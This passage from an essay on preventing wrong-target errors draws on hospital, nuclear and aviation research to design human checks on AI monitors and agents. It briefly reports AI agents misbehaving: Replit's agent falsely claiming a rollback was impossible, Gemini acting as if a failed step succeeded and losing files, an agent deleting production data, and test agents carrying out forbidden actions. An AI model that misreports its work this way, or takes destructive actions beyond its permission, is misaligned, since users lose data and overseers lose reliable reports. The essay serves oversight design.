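Haga (2017), in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, writes that the group doing both made significantly fewer errors than the others. The benefit of speaking alone was not statistically significant. Haga says the researchers randomly assigned participants to the four conditions, but a Kyoto University Hospital safety bulletin, *京大病院医療安全情報77* (2015), says each person made 100 presses of each of four kinds. This difference affects how much individual skill could have influenced the result.

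The trial is more relevant than most because pressing the wrong button is a small-scale wrong-target slip. But choosing the right button is much easier than finding the right valve. The buttons differed by colour, and the participants had nothing else to do and were told to point every time.

A later experiment at Rikkyo University came closer to the problem at Surry and Calvert Cliffs. In Takahashi and Haga's *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* ("the effect of pointing and calling on memory"), 16 students saw an instruction for four seconds, for example to set motor 1A to 1954 revolutions per minute. In half of the trials, they pointed at the instruction and read it aloud. After a distracting task, they had to find the right device among 16 that differed only in model number and enter the setting.

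Takahashi and Haga found that pointing and calling reduced students' errors in entering a setting but had no significant effect on their errors in choosing a device. They suggest this is because the students had to recall the setting but only recognise the device, and conclude that preventing people from choosing the wrong device may need a different remedy.

The students pointed only at the instruction, so the study didn't test pointing at the valve. But it does give a reason not to apply the 84% figure to every kind of pointing. A worker who reads the job sheet aloud in the office and then walks silently to the equipment has rehearsed the instruction but not the step of identifying the equipment.

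The other difficulty with pointing and calling is getting people to do it. Kyoto University Hospital surveyed its departments in 2015 after reports of mistaken patients and body parts increased. In the nursing units, 26 heads said most of their staff pointed and called, and one said hardly anyone did. In the medical departments, 8 said most did and 17 said hardly anyone did. At a building site in Osaka, Hamaguchi (2021, master's thesis) watched 70 tasks that required pointing and calling and never saw anyone do it.

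### When there is no time

Critics of these routines say they waste seconds in an emergency, and the objection has some merit. Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, accept that pointing and calling is useless or even harmful where speed matters more than accuracy. They add that operators who must do it for a long series of signals can become overloaded and make more errors.

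Aviation has a partial answer for emergencies that don't allow time for reading. Crews learn some steps by heart, called memory items, and complete them before opening the checklist. These steps can still include a check on the target. On the Boeing 737, the memory items for an engine fire call for the pilots to confirm the thrust lever, the fuel cutoff and the fire switch before moving each one.

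The electronic-checklist experiment suggested that memorised steps can also discourage crews from gathering information, so the second pilot's look at the instruments should be one of the memorised steps.

The TransAsia crew had ample time for a five-second confirmation in the 45 seconds before the captain shut down the healthy engine, and the Kegworth crew also had time to look again. Two accidents can't prove that hurried crews usually choose the wrong engine, because hurried shutdowns of the correct engine rarely become well known.

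Routine time pressure may do less damage than people fear. Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations on the 15 flights that were running late, though running late is much less urgent than an emergency such as an engine fire. In a bachelor's thesis from Osaka University, Kajita (2017) found that pointing and calling still reduced errors when participants had to hurry. Her task involved some searching, which pointing may have made easier. In her second experiment, people responded faster under time pressure, possibly because they spent less time on each part of the gesture.

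Whether a confirmation is worth the delay depends on how often the first choice is wrong. Suppose instance 17 is deleting ten files a second, and a confirmation takes five seconds and catches half of all wrong choices. Each confirmation allows 50 more files to be deleted. Stopping the wrong instance lets the deletions run for another eleven minutes, which destroys 6,600. The confirmation then saves files on average if the first choice is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. An engineer reading a clear alarm might be wrong less often than that and should perhaps act without confirming. The AI methods tested in 2026 named the wrong agent in at least 15% of failed runs, so a company acting on their suggestions should take the five seconds to confirm.

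### "Restart node B?"

Suppose an AI system monitoring a group of servers detects a fault and asks the engineer on duty, "Restart node B?" She says yes.

She would have given the same one-word answer if the system had named node C. She can give it without opening a display or knowing what is wrong, and after twenty correct suggestions she probably will. Answering "checked" on the old cockpit checklist had the same weakness, but here the question also names the node, so she doesn't have to identify it herself.

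In a better version, the AI system reports a fault in the group and prompts her to enter which node to restart and what is wrong with it, without showing its own proposal. She opens a monitoring display that reads directly from the servers, finds the faulty node and enters "pay-4c9, disk writes stalled since 14:02". An ordinary program compares her identifier and symptom with those in the proposal. The restart goes ahead only if both match; otherwise, the screen shows the two answers side by side.

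Nobody appears to have tested this exchange on working engineers. It combines saying the value aloud, as in the checklist, with looking at the instruments, as in the engine shutdown. The table is inferred from what each version compares.

| What has gone wrong | She answers "yes" | She enters identifier and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system names a healthy node | The restart hits the wrong node unless she chooses to look | The identifiers differ, and the restart stops |
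| She reads the row next to the right one | Doesn't arise | The identifiers differ, delaying a correct restart |
| The display and the AI system use the same outdated list of names | The wrong node restarts | The wrong node restarts |
| A database fault makes a payment server fail, and both blame the payment server | The wrong node restarts | The wrong node restarts |

The last two rows are cases of dependence, in which her evidence has the same flaw as the machine's. The exchange also loses most of its value if the AI system's proposal is visible in another window, because she can copy the identifier from there, and the program will then compare the proposal with itself.

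The symptom is there partly because of Delta 1141. An engineer who restarts pay-4c9 every week can type its name as automatically as the first officer said "fifteen", but she can't know from habit that the disk writes stalled at 14:02. The symptom can also reveal a disagreement about the fault when the node is right. If she reports stalled disk writes and the proposal lists a memory leak as the cause, the identifiers match, but one of the two accounts of the fault is wrong, and a restart may not be the right fix.

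## Which labels, displays and confirmation steps prevent the error?

In a hospital trial, clinicians who had to type a patient's initials, gender and age before placing orders had about 40% lower odds of a detected wrong-patient error than clinicians who got no prompt. A single click to confirm the patient lowered the odds by only 16%. Hospitals can test this in randomised trials because their ordering systems record every order. Nuclear plants have tried coloured labels and bar codes, but the main study of those programmes reports no error rates. In all of this research, people chose the target without advice from an AI system.

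### Counting the orders that clinicians take back

Clinicians order drugs, tests and procedures through a patient's electronic record. If they have the wrong record open, the order goes to the wrong patient. Voluntary reports once suggested that an average hospital had about nine such errors a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

The retract-and-reorder measure finds many more by searching the system for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these sequences and confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders, and that one inpatient in 37 had an order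 meant for someone else.

Some of the other sequences were coincidences. For example, a doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same test for the next patient.

Researchers telephoned the clinicians within hours, while they still remembered what had happened. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors in these interviews. Clicking on the name next to the intended one explained only 10.6%, although earlier focus groups and surveys had suggested this cause. An interruption can lead to a slip even when a doctor knows which patient needs the drug. She might open one patient's record, take a question about another patient, and then enter the second patient's order in the record that is still open.

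The measure counts an error only if the clinician who made it also corrects it. It misses an order that a pharmacist stops, one that the clinician cancels after eleven minutes, and any error that nobody notices. It probably also misses most misidentifications, because a clinician who has confused two patients' diagnoses has no reason to cancel the order. Nobody knows what share of all wrong-patient orders the measure detects.

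Spector and colleagues defend the use of caught errors, arguing that they have the same causes as harmful ones and are up to 100 times as common. This is a good reason to use them to compare two ordering screens, provided that neither screen changes how often people notice their errors. Suppose doctors place 100 wrong orders and catch 60. A new display prevents 20 of the 100 and helps doctors catch 64 of the remaining 80. Uncaught errors fall from 40 to 16, but caught errors rise from 60 to 64. A screen that made doctors overconfident could lower the number of caught errors without preventing any errors.

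### One click or three details

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. The first group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to continue. The third could not reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. AHRQ PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2014), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, calls the third design a forcing function, which blocks an action until the user completes a required step.

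The trial covered 901,776 order sessions. A session is a series of orders that one clinician places for one patient.

| Step required | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Typing initials, gender and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

The two intervals don't overlap, so typing very probably worked better than clicking.

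A clinician can click to confirm a patient without reading the name, because the click is the same for every patient. Typing the patient's details can catch an error in two ways. If she types the details of the patient she has in mind while another patient's record is open, they usually won't match and the system will stop her. If she copies them from the screen, they will match, but she has to read them and may notice that they belong to someone else. The overall error rates can't separate these two effects, so a hospital could learn more by recording how often the system rejects an entry.

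Both prompts appeared when the clinician opened the order screen, so neither would catch an error caused by a later interruption. Columbia University says that, partly because of this trial, a US government guide recommends typing the patient's initials just before signing the order. Checking later makes sense given how many errors follow interruptions, but the trial tested an earlier check that also required gender and age.

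### What the typing costs

If typing takes five seconds per session, it adds up to about 139 hours over 100,000 sessions. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records (2019)*, a later trial using the same measure, gives error rates for three hospital settings. In the table, typing is assumed to prevent 40% of the detected errors in every setting.

| Setting | Sessions with a detected error, per 100,000 | Prevented by typing | Hours of typing per session with an error prevented |
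|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 160 | 64 | 2.2 |
| Inpatient wards | 185 | 74 | 1.9 |
| Outpatient clinics | 8 | 3.2 | 43 |

The same step takes about twenty times as much time per error prevented in a clinic as on a ward. Preventing harm takes even more time in every setting, because clinicians would have cancelled the errors in this table within 10 minutes anyway. The main benefit comes from preventing errors they would not have caught. If there were one such error for every ten in the table, and typing prevented the same share of them, a ward would spend about 19 hours typing for each one prevented. That might be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for a repeat blood test.

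### When the typed identifier comes from the wrong place

Many websites make users type a project's name before deleting it, and show the name just above the text box. A user can copy the name without thinking about which project she meant to delete. Copying slows her down, and she may notice an unfamiliar name, but the website checks only that she typed the name of the project she selected, so she can pass the check even if she selected the wrong one.

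An AI system's proposal can cause the same problem. If the system wrongly identifies instance 71 as the one at fault and the overseer has to type "71" to confirm, she can type it correctly and still stop the wrong instance.

Typing in patient details may have worked well in the hospital trial because clinicians often know their patients. A doctor who has just seen a 45-year-old woman can enter her age and gender without looking at the screen. An overseer with forty copies of one agent has no such memory of instance 17, so she has to look up the number, and the check's reliability depends on where she looks.

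Two targets may also share the details that the system checks. Twin girls in a newborn unit can have the same initials, gender and age, so a clinician with the wrong twin's record open would pass the check.

A system can catch some misidentifications, which typing can't, by comparing the order with the patient's diagnoses. Columbia University's *Grants* describes an alert that appears when a clinician orders a drug for a condition missing from the patient's list of problems, such as metformin for someone with no record of diabetes. AHRQ PSNet's *Indication based prescribing prevents wrong patient medication errors* (2015) summarises a study of a similar alert, which prompted for an appropriate diagnosis and correctly identified some errors. The check works only if the list of problems is reasonably complete, and it can't distinguish between two patients who both have diabetes.

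### Getting used to the prompt

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and hospital researchers call the result alert fatigue. At the 2019 trial's overall error rate, a clinician who had to confirm the patient in every session would see about 1,100 prompts for each one that preceded a detected error. In the outpatient clinics, the figure would be about 12,500.

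Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, note that many electronic prompts, including some designed to prevent wrong-patient orders, lose some of their effect over time. The trial of the clicking and typing steps lasted only about half a year, so it can't show how well either would work after several years. Typing may stay effective longer because the clinician can't enter the right details purely from habit, though she can get into the habit of copying them from the top of the screen.

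Users of AI agents face a similar problem when an agent asks permission for each command. Some switch the prompts off, as Grigorev had, and others may leave them on but approve nearly everything.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them have the wrong target. A user who reads them and catches all 10 errors approves 99% of the requests, while one who never reads approves 100%. A lower rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since a user could refuse 70 harmless requests for being inconvenient and still approve all 10 wrong ones.

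The useful figure is the share of wrong requests that people refuse. Skitka could measure this in her flight-task experiments because she had planted the aid's errors. A company could measure it by occasionally inserting a request that names the wrong server, with the command disabled so that approving the request does no harm.

### Patient photographs

A patient's photograph at the top of the record can remind clinicians whose record they have open without interrupting them. Salmasian and colleagues examined 2,558,746 orders placed in a Boston emergency department between July 2017 and June 2019. Clinicians placed 23% of them with the patient's photograph on screen. The measured error rate was 133 per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without, an odds ratio of 0.72.

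This was an observational study, and patients with photographs differed from those without. The sickest patients were less likely to have had their picture taken, but clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with them. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.57. When the researchers counted sessions instead of orders, the ratio was 0.65 with or without adjustment.

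The error rate fell more slowly than these estimates predict, which casts some doubt on them. The hospital began a campaign to photograph more patients in July 2018, and the share of orders with a photograph then rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If photographs prevented 53 errors per 100,000 orders, as the simple comparison suggests, the department's overall error rate should have fallen by a little over 1 per 100,000 each month. Salmasian and colleagues cite the decline as support for a causal effect, but the reported fall was only 0.19 per 100,000 a month, about a sixth of that. Photographs may prevent fewer errors than the comparison suggests, or something else may have been raising the error rate at the same time.

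The programme's six handheld devices and accessories cost the hospital under $1,600, and it expected to spend about $1,000 a year on upkeep, not counting staff time for training and taking pictures. Clinicians had nothing extra to do when placing an order. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of an error with photographs in a children's hospital system, but that study was also observational.

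A randomised trial has since given better evidence. It ran at three academic medical centres from November 2021, with 10,426 participants, according to Syfrah's *NCT03626766* (2018), a copy of the trial's registry entry. In one records system, the researchers assigned clinicians to one of four displays:

- no photograph
- a photograph in the banner at the top of the record
- a photograph in a pop-up that the clinician had to click
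- both the banner and the pop-up

All three photograph groups placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient than the group without photographs, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency that supports research on healthcare quality. Results for the banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. Jason Adelman, who led the trial, told the agency that adding the pop-up brought only a small, statistically insignificant improvement and was probably not worth the extra alert fatigue.

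The summary gives no effect sizes, so the 0.72 from Boston should not be quoted as the trial's result. No group in this part of the trial clicked through a pop-up without a photograph, so we can't tell how much of the pop-up's benefit came from the click. The banner group had nothing to click, so its result is the clearest evidence that the photographs themselves help.

### One open record or four

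Some safety experts recommend letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, since a clinician can't enter an order in a record that isn't open. The 2019 trial tested this with 3,356 clinicians between October 2015 and April 2017. Half could open one record at a time, and the other half could open up to four.

The clinicians placed more than 12 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions. The restricted group had errors in 90.7 sessions per 100,000 and the unrestricted group in 88.0, a difference well within what chance could produce. In a Columbia University survey, the same clinicians strongly preferred being able to open several records.

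Clinicians in the unrestricted group had only one record open in 66% of their sessions, so the two groups worked the same way for most of the trial. Averaging over all sessions would have diluted any extra risk from the other third, so the result does not show that having several records open is harmless.

The emergency department provides a better test because about 65% of the unrestricted group's sessions there involved more than one open record. The two groups again had almost the same error rate, but the confidence interval includes odds of an error about 20% higher in the unrestricted group. If sessions with several open records accounted for all of that increase, errors would be about 30% more likely in those sessions, and the trial could have missed an increase of that size.

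The difference appears smaller in the Boston data, where each additional open workspace was associated with 6% higher odds of an error. However, some workspaces showed the same patient, and busy clinicians may both open more workspaces and make more errors.

Across all settings, the trial's confidence interval makes it unlikely that restricting clinicians to one open record at a time would have cut errors by much more than 10%. This may be because a doctor who is interrupted can forget whose record is open, even when it is the only one.

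### Names that people can tell apart

Newborns often have no first name when they arrive in intensive care, so hospitals used to enter them under names like "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". One 50-bed unit switched to names based on the mother's first name, so these became "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else in the unit might have contributed. The main American hospital accreditor has required distinct names for newborns since January 2019.

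The new names helped only babies without a twin or other sibling in the unit. Clinicians continued to confuse twins, whose new names, such as "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl", differed by a single character, like the valve numbers at Surry.

Photographs are unlikely to help here because newborns look too much alike. Researchers at Columbia therefore designed a trial in which parents choose a picture for each baby, such as a lion, a spaceship or a clover, to appear at the bedside and in the record. No two babies in the unit have the same picture at the same time. Copies of an AI agent can't be told apart by appearance either, and naming them worker-1 and worker-2 gives them the kind of label that failed for twins.

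### Labels, colours and bar codes at nuclear plants

By 1986, several nuclear plants had begun programmes to make similar equipment easier to distinguish. Persinko and Ramey-Smith describe four measures. The last column of the table is inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | How it worked | Wrong target that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Unique component names (Salem) | A computer printed worksheets and tags that matched the labels on the equipment | Someone requested the wrong component |
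| Colour-coding (Turkey Point) | Coloured stripes on walls, cabinets and equipment bases guided workers to the right area | The wrong valve in the right area |
| Bar codes (Peach Bottom) | The operator would scan the valve with a handheld terminal to confirm that it was the right one | The work order named the wrong valve, or the operator scanned one valve and turned another |
| Separate procedures for each unit (Turkey Point) | The operator saw only one unit's instructions | The operator picked up the other unit's procedure |

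The plants' reasons for these measures were sound, but Persinko and Ramey-Smith report no before-and-after error rates for any of them. Peach Bottom had labelled only 13,000 of its roughly 40,000 manual valves and was not yet using the scanners, and the company was having difficulty putting the system into practice. The NRC found in 1987 that the industry's error rate had not changed much, but that does not show whether the measures work, because only some plants had adopted them and several programmes were incomplete.

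Of the four, unique names have the closest support from hospital research, in the study of newborns. That study also suggests that unique valve numbers aren't enough if they look almost the same. People can tell two units apart by colour at a glance, but the Dresden operator opened the wrong unit's valve despite the coloured floors.

Giving each unit its own procedures is similar to limiting clinicians to one open record, since both keep the other target out of view. The limit had no measurable benefit in hospitals, but that is only weak evidence against separate procedures because the errors may differ. A clinician with one record open may have forgotten whose it is, whereas operators using shared procedures were reading instructions for the wrong unit.

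Unlike a better label, a bar code reader doesn't depend on the operator reading carefully. It compares the valve's code with the work order even if he is tired or sure that he is in the right place. It would probably have caught the error at Bugey, where the technician had the right number on his sheet but was at the wrong equipment. It can't help if the label is wrong, and at McGuire an incorrect temporary label, written in marker pen, contributed to one of the errors.

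Salem's computer also kept a record of each valve's position, covering about 30,000 items, and operators printed a list of inoperable equipment at the end of every shift. But the record contained only what operators entered. If an operator meant to close valve 001B, closed 3-084A instead and reported the job done, as probably happened at Turkey Point, the record would show 001B as closed and 3-084A as open. The next shift's list would then leave out the pump he had disabled.

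## How should target checks be designed for AI-assisted work?

A target check should make the operator look for the target in raw evidence before seeing the AI system's suggestion, and it should be stricter when the action can't be undone. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested, practices from nuclear plants and hospitals, and plain reasoning, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. The newest evidence comes from simulations in which people approved or refused an AI agent's requests. These mostly tested whether an action was allowed rather than whether it had the right target.

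### One faulty instance out of four

An online shop runs four instances of an AI agent that pays refunds. They share a checkpoint, instructions and tools, but each has a permanent identifier (refund:4be2, refund:9d07, refund:a315 or refund:e68c) and its own credential with the payment company. The shop needs at least three instances to handle the daytime load.

At 10:42, a315 starts paying some refunds twice, about once a minute. Customers write in, and 9d07 happens to answer most of them. A separate AI system, the monitor, reads the agents' logs and recommends an instance to isolate. Isolating an instance cuts it off from customers and payments but leaves it running, so the operator can reconnect it later. The monitor may correctly pick a315, or it may pick 9d07, whose log is full of messages about double refunds.

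| Step | What the operator sees, says, types and checks | If the monitor has wrongly named 9d07 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | At 10:53 the screen reports duplicate refunds but names no instance. She opens the shop's payment records and finds eleven duplicates, all under a315's credential. | She sees the same records, because the screen still hides the monitor's answer. |
| Name | She types "refund:a315, eleven duplicates since 10:42". The monitor's answer appears, with the closest alternative and the difference between the two. The answers match. | The answers differ, which blocks the command. She asks a colleague, "Which instance is paying twice?" He reads the payment company's own records and answers "a315". |
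| Find | The system looks up a315, which has been running since 06:15. A preview shows that isolating it will interrupt 31 conversations and leave three instances. She checks that it started before the first duplicate. | The same, once they have settled on a315. |
| Act | She says on the team's call, "Isolating a315, three left", and clicks. The system looks up the identifier again and goes ahead only if nothing in the preview has changed. | If she had given in and accepted 9d07, this step would isolate a healthy instance. |
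| Confirm | She watches the payment records for five minutes and sees no new duplicates. | With 9d07 isolated, the duplicates continue. She reconnects it and then isolates a315. |

The five minutes are based on how often the fault occurs. If duplicates arrive at random about once a minute, the chance of seeing none while the faulty instance is still running is about 14% over two minutes and less than 1% over five.

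This last step can catch an error that all the earlier ones miss. If an engineer had swapped two instances' credentials when installing them, the operator, her colleague and possibly the monitor would all identify the same wrong instance as the source, but isolating it would not stop the duplicates.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Design choice | Status | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
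| She looks at raw evidence before the suggestion | Tested, with mixed results | She can't simply agree with an answer she hasn't seen |
| The monitor shows the closest alternative and what distinguishes it | Reasoned | It gives her one specific fact to check |
| The system looks up the identifier again before acting | Reasoned | A name or file can change its meaning after approval, as Grigorev's state file did |
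| The checker uses a different data source | Carried over from nuclear reliability engineering | Two people who read the same faulty record tend to make the same error |
| A preview shows what else the action affects | Tested, but on forbidden actions instead of wrong targets | The command alone often omits the fact that matters |
| She confirms the effect before anyone touches a second instance | Carried over from nuclear plants | The wrong choice does most damage when a duplicate is already out of service |

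Researchers have studied the first choice longest. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) tested three designs that made people think harder before accepting an AI system's advice. The 199 participants over-relied on the AI less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which three such designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs may have failed there because no record can show how dangerous a patient will be, whereas the payment records can show which credential paid twice.

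Displaying the closest alternative is untested, but research on explanations gives it some support. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. In the example, the monitor's display might read "9d07, closest alternative a315; double refunds appear 14 times in 9d07's log and never in a315's". The operator can open one of those 14 entries and see that a customer wrote it.

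In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor a file built from data that was not supposed to leave the company.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
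|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each version.

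The previews in that experiment were always correct. A wrong preview could mislead people badly, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of that risk. Their software builds the preview from recorded events and never from the agent's account. The refund system should likewise itself count the instances in service instead of relying on the monitor.

### Grading by reversibility and urgency

Requiring all five steps for every restart would waste time and teach people to hurry through them.

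| | It can wait | It is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as isolating one instance while three others run | A program compares the operator's answer with the monitor's | Isolate the likeliest instance at once, then go through the evidence |
| Hard to undo, such as deleting an instance's stored data | All five steps, plus a second person with a different data source | Isolate now, and delete later with the full check |

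Cutting off an instance usually ends the harm as fast as deleting it, and the operator can undo the cutoff if she chose the wrong instance. This matters most for serious faults, because people under pressure tend to assume that these need a drastic remedy.

The same action can belong in different rows depending on the state of the service. Isolating a315 is easy to undo while all four instances are in service. If e68c is already down for maintenance, isolating a315 leaves two instances, which can't carry the load, and reconnecting a315 won't bring back customers who gave up. The system therefore has to grade each action based on the service's current state.

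An agent shouldn't grade the risk of actions, since Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple fixed-rule gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the confirmation prompt could also show whether the user can recover from the action, with an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

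Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT requests into three groups, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to production systems. Because the scheme sorts requests by type, it can miss harm that depends on the target. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, but a reset that gives the wrong person access to an account could expose private mail, which can't be undone.

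### Delayed deletion, narrow permissions and a lock

With delayed deletion, a delete command cuts off access to the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours that Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident. Access must end immediately because, if the data stayed available until the deadline, nobody would notice the wrong target until it was gone. A 48-hour delay works well for a database that customers use every minute, but an archive that an accountant opens once a quarter needs a longer one. Delayed deletion also fails if the agent has permission to skip the waiting period.

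In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends preparing for recovery with read-only backups, stored earlier versions and a log written before each operation. He also argues for keeping recovery outside the agent's control. He describes a case in which Google's Gemini agent failed to create a folder, proceeded as if it had succeeded, and lost a user's files by trying to move them into it. The agent then tried to recover the files from the nonexistent folder.

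Permissions can also be limited to one environment, so that a staging credential can't delete production storage, whatever identifier the agent supplies. This limit would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, unless staging and production shared a volume. It wouldn't stop the refund operator from choosing the wrong instance, because all four are in production. For that, the system could issue a credential that works only on the instance she approves and expires after five minutes. If she approved a315, the agent couldn't isolate 9d07 by mistake. But the credential wouldn't prevent the error if she approved 9d07.

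The third measure is a lock that prevents two redundant channels from being out of service at the same time. In the example, a program counts the instances in service and blocks any command that would leave fewer than three. It has to handle commands one at a time. Otherwise, if two operators isolated different instances in the same second, both commands might get through. At Hatch in 1982, such a lock on the inlet valves would have stopped workers from closing off the only working loop. Kubernetes has a similar limit, called a disruption budget, but it doesn't block someone from deleting a copy directly.

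A lock limits the damage from a wrong choice but doesn't make the right choice more likely. It can also slow the correction. If the operator has isolated 9d07 by mistake, the lock stops her from isolating a315, which keeps paying twice. The system should therefore offer a swap that reconnects 9d07, waits until it is serving customers and then isolates a315. In the rare case that two instances are faulty, she will need to override the lock, and the override should require the full check with a second person.

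### What 20 seconds costs in a week

| Actions a week | Time spent on 20-second checks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 | 55.6 hours |

One person can fit 33 minutes into a working week. The second figure would take about 1.4 full-time employees doing nothing else. Both figures hold only if the screen opens the right records at the right time. If the operator needed ten minutes per action to find the evidence, even 100 actions would take nearly 17 hours.

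Twenty seconds is a realistic time for someone to spend on a prompt, judging by the median times of 16 to 39 seconds in the experiment on previews. People may also spend much less. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve or block each of the 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

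People's attention to approval prompts declines before the working day ends. According to Hyrax, a software blog that reports figures from Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers an automatic alternative to the prompts. But if the decline is close to that, the number of prompts matters a great deal. At 100 actions a week, an operator sees about 20 a day. At 10,000 a week, an operator checking continuously would reach the fiftieth prompt in 17 minutes. If 1% of the suggested actions named the wrong target and the operator stopped 5% of those, 95 wrong actions would still go through each week.

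A few dozen checks per day is probably near the limit for one person, though this estimate rests on thin evidence. Many users give up checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically.

Approving a whole plan reduces the number of prompts. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or change their minds about them more often. But one approval then covers many objects, as it did at Atlassian, so the plan should list every target with its type and current use.

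Standing rules worked less well in Yan's study. One group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, and did not reliably save time.

### A person in the selection step, or technical limits?

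Programs don't get tired, and they can catch errors that people miss. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's classifier (a model that decides whether to block each action) caught 89% of the commands that the human testers mostly missed. In software tests by Hossain and colleagues, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs without an automatic gate and in 6 with it. The agent still completed 100 of 120 permitted tasks with the gate, down from 104. But the gate needs good records. When the researchers withheld some, the agent completed only 76.7% of its permitted tasks.

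But these tools recognise forbidden or dangerous kinds of action, and isolating 9d07 is the same kind of action as isolating a315. The operator has permission for both. A classifier that looks for destructive commands has no basis for stopping either one. A person or a tool still has to establish which instance is paying twice, and a person may know something that no log records, such as a colleague's change to a315's settings that morning.

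This is a good argument for keeping a human operator only if she looks at the evidence. If she accepts whatever the monitor identifies, she adds a delay without catching its errors, and the company can blame her for them.

For easily reversed actions, a company could let a program choose the target. The program would isolate one instance, watch the payments for five minutes, and, if the duplicates continued, reconnect it and try the next. If it tried a315 last, the search would take 20 minutes and allow about 15 more duplicate refunds before the program isolated a315, while an operator with the right records could find a315 in about a minute. The program is still the better choice when there are thousands of such faults a week and each costs little. For deletions, a company needs both technical limits and a person who chooses the target from separate evidence. The limits should come first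 because they reduce the damage whether the person or the AI system makes the mistake.

### Current guidance

Cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets and deleting critical records, and should never leave that decision to the agent. The guidance also recommends minimum permissions, short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, and several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

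That last recommendation fits the refund example well. The agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker, because this adds little if all the agents read the same log. The agencies also say which actions need human approval, but not how the approver should identify the target.

IMDA also wants human approval for irreversible actions, and prefers fixed access controls to instructions in an agent's prompt. It advises keeping approval requests short instead of showing people long logs or raw data. Reviewers can still look at raw evidence first if it is short, such as eleven payment records filtered by time. An ordinary program should do the filtering, because a monitor that has already attributed the problem to 9d07 might select the records that support its answer.

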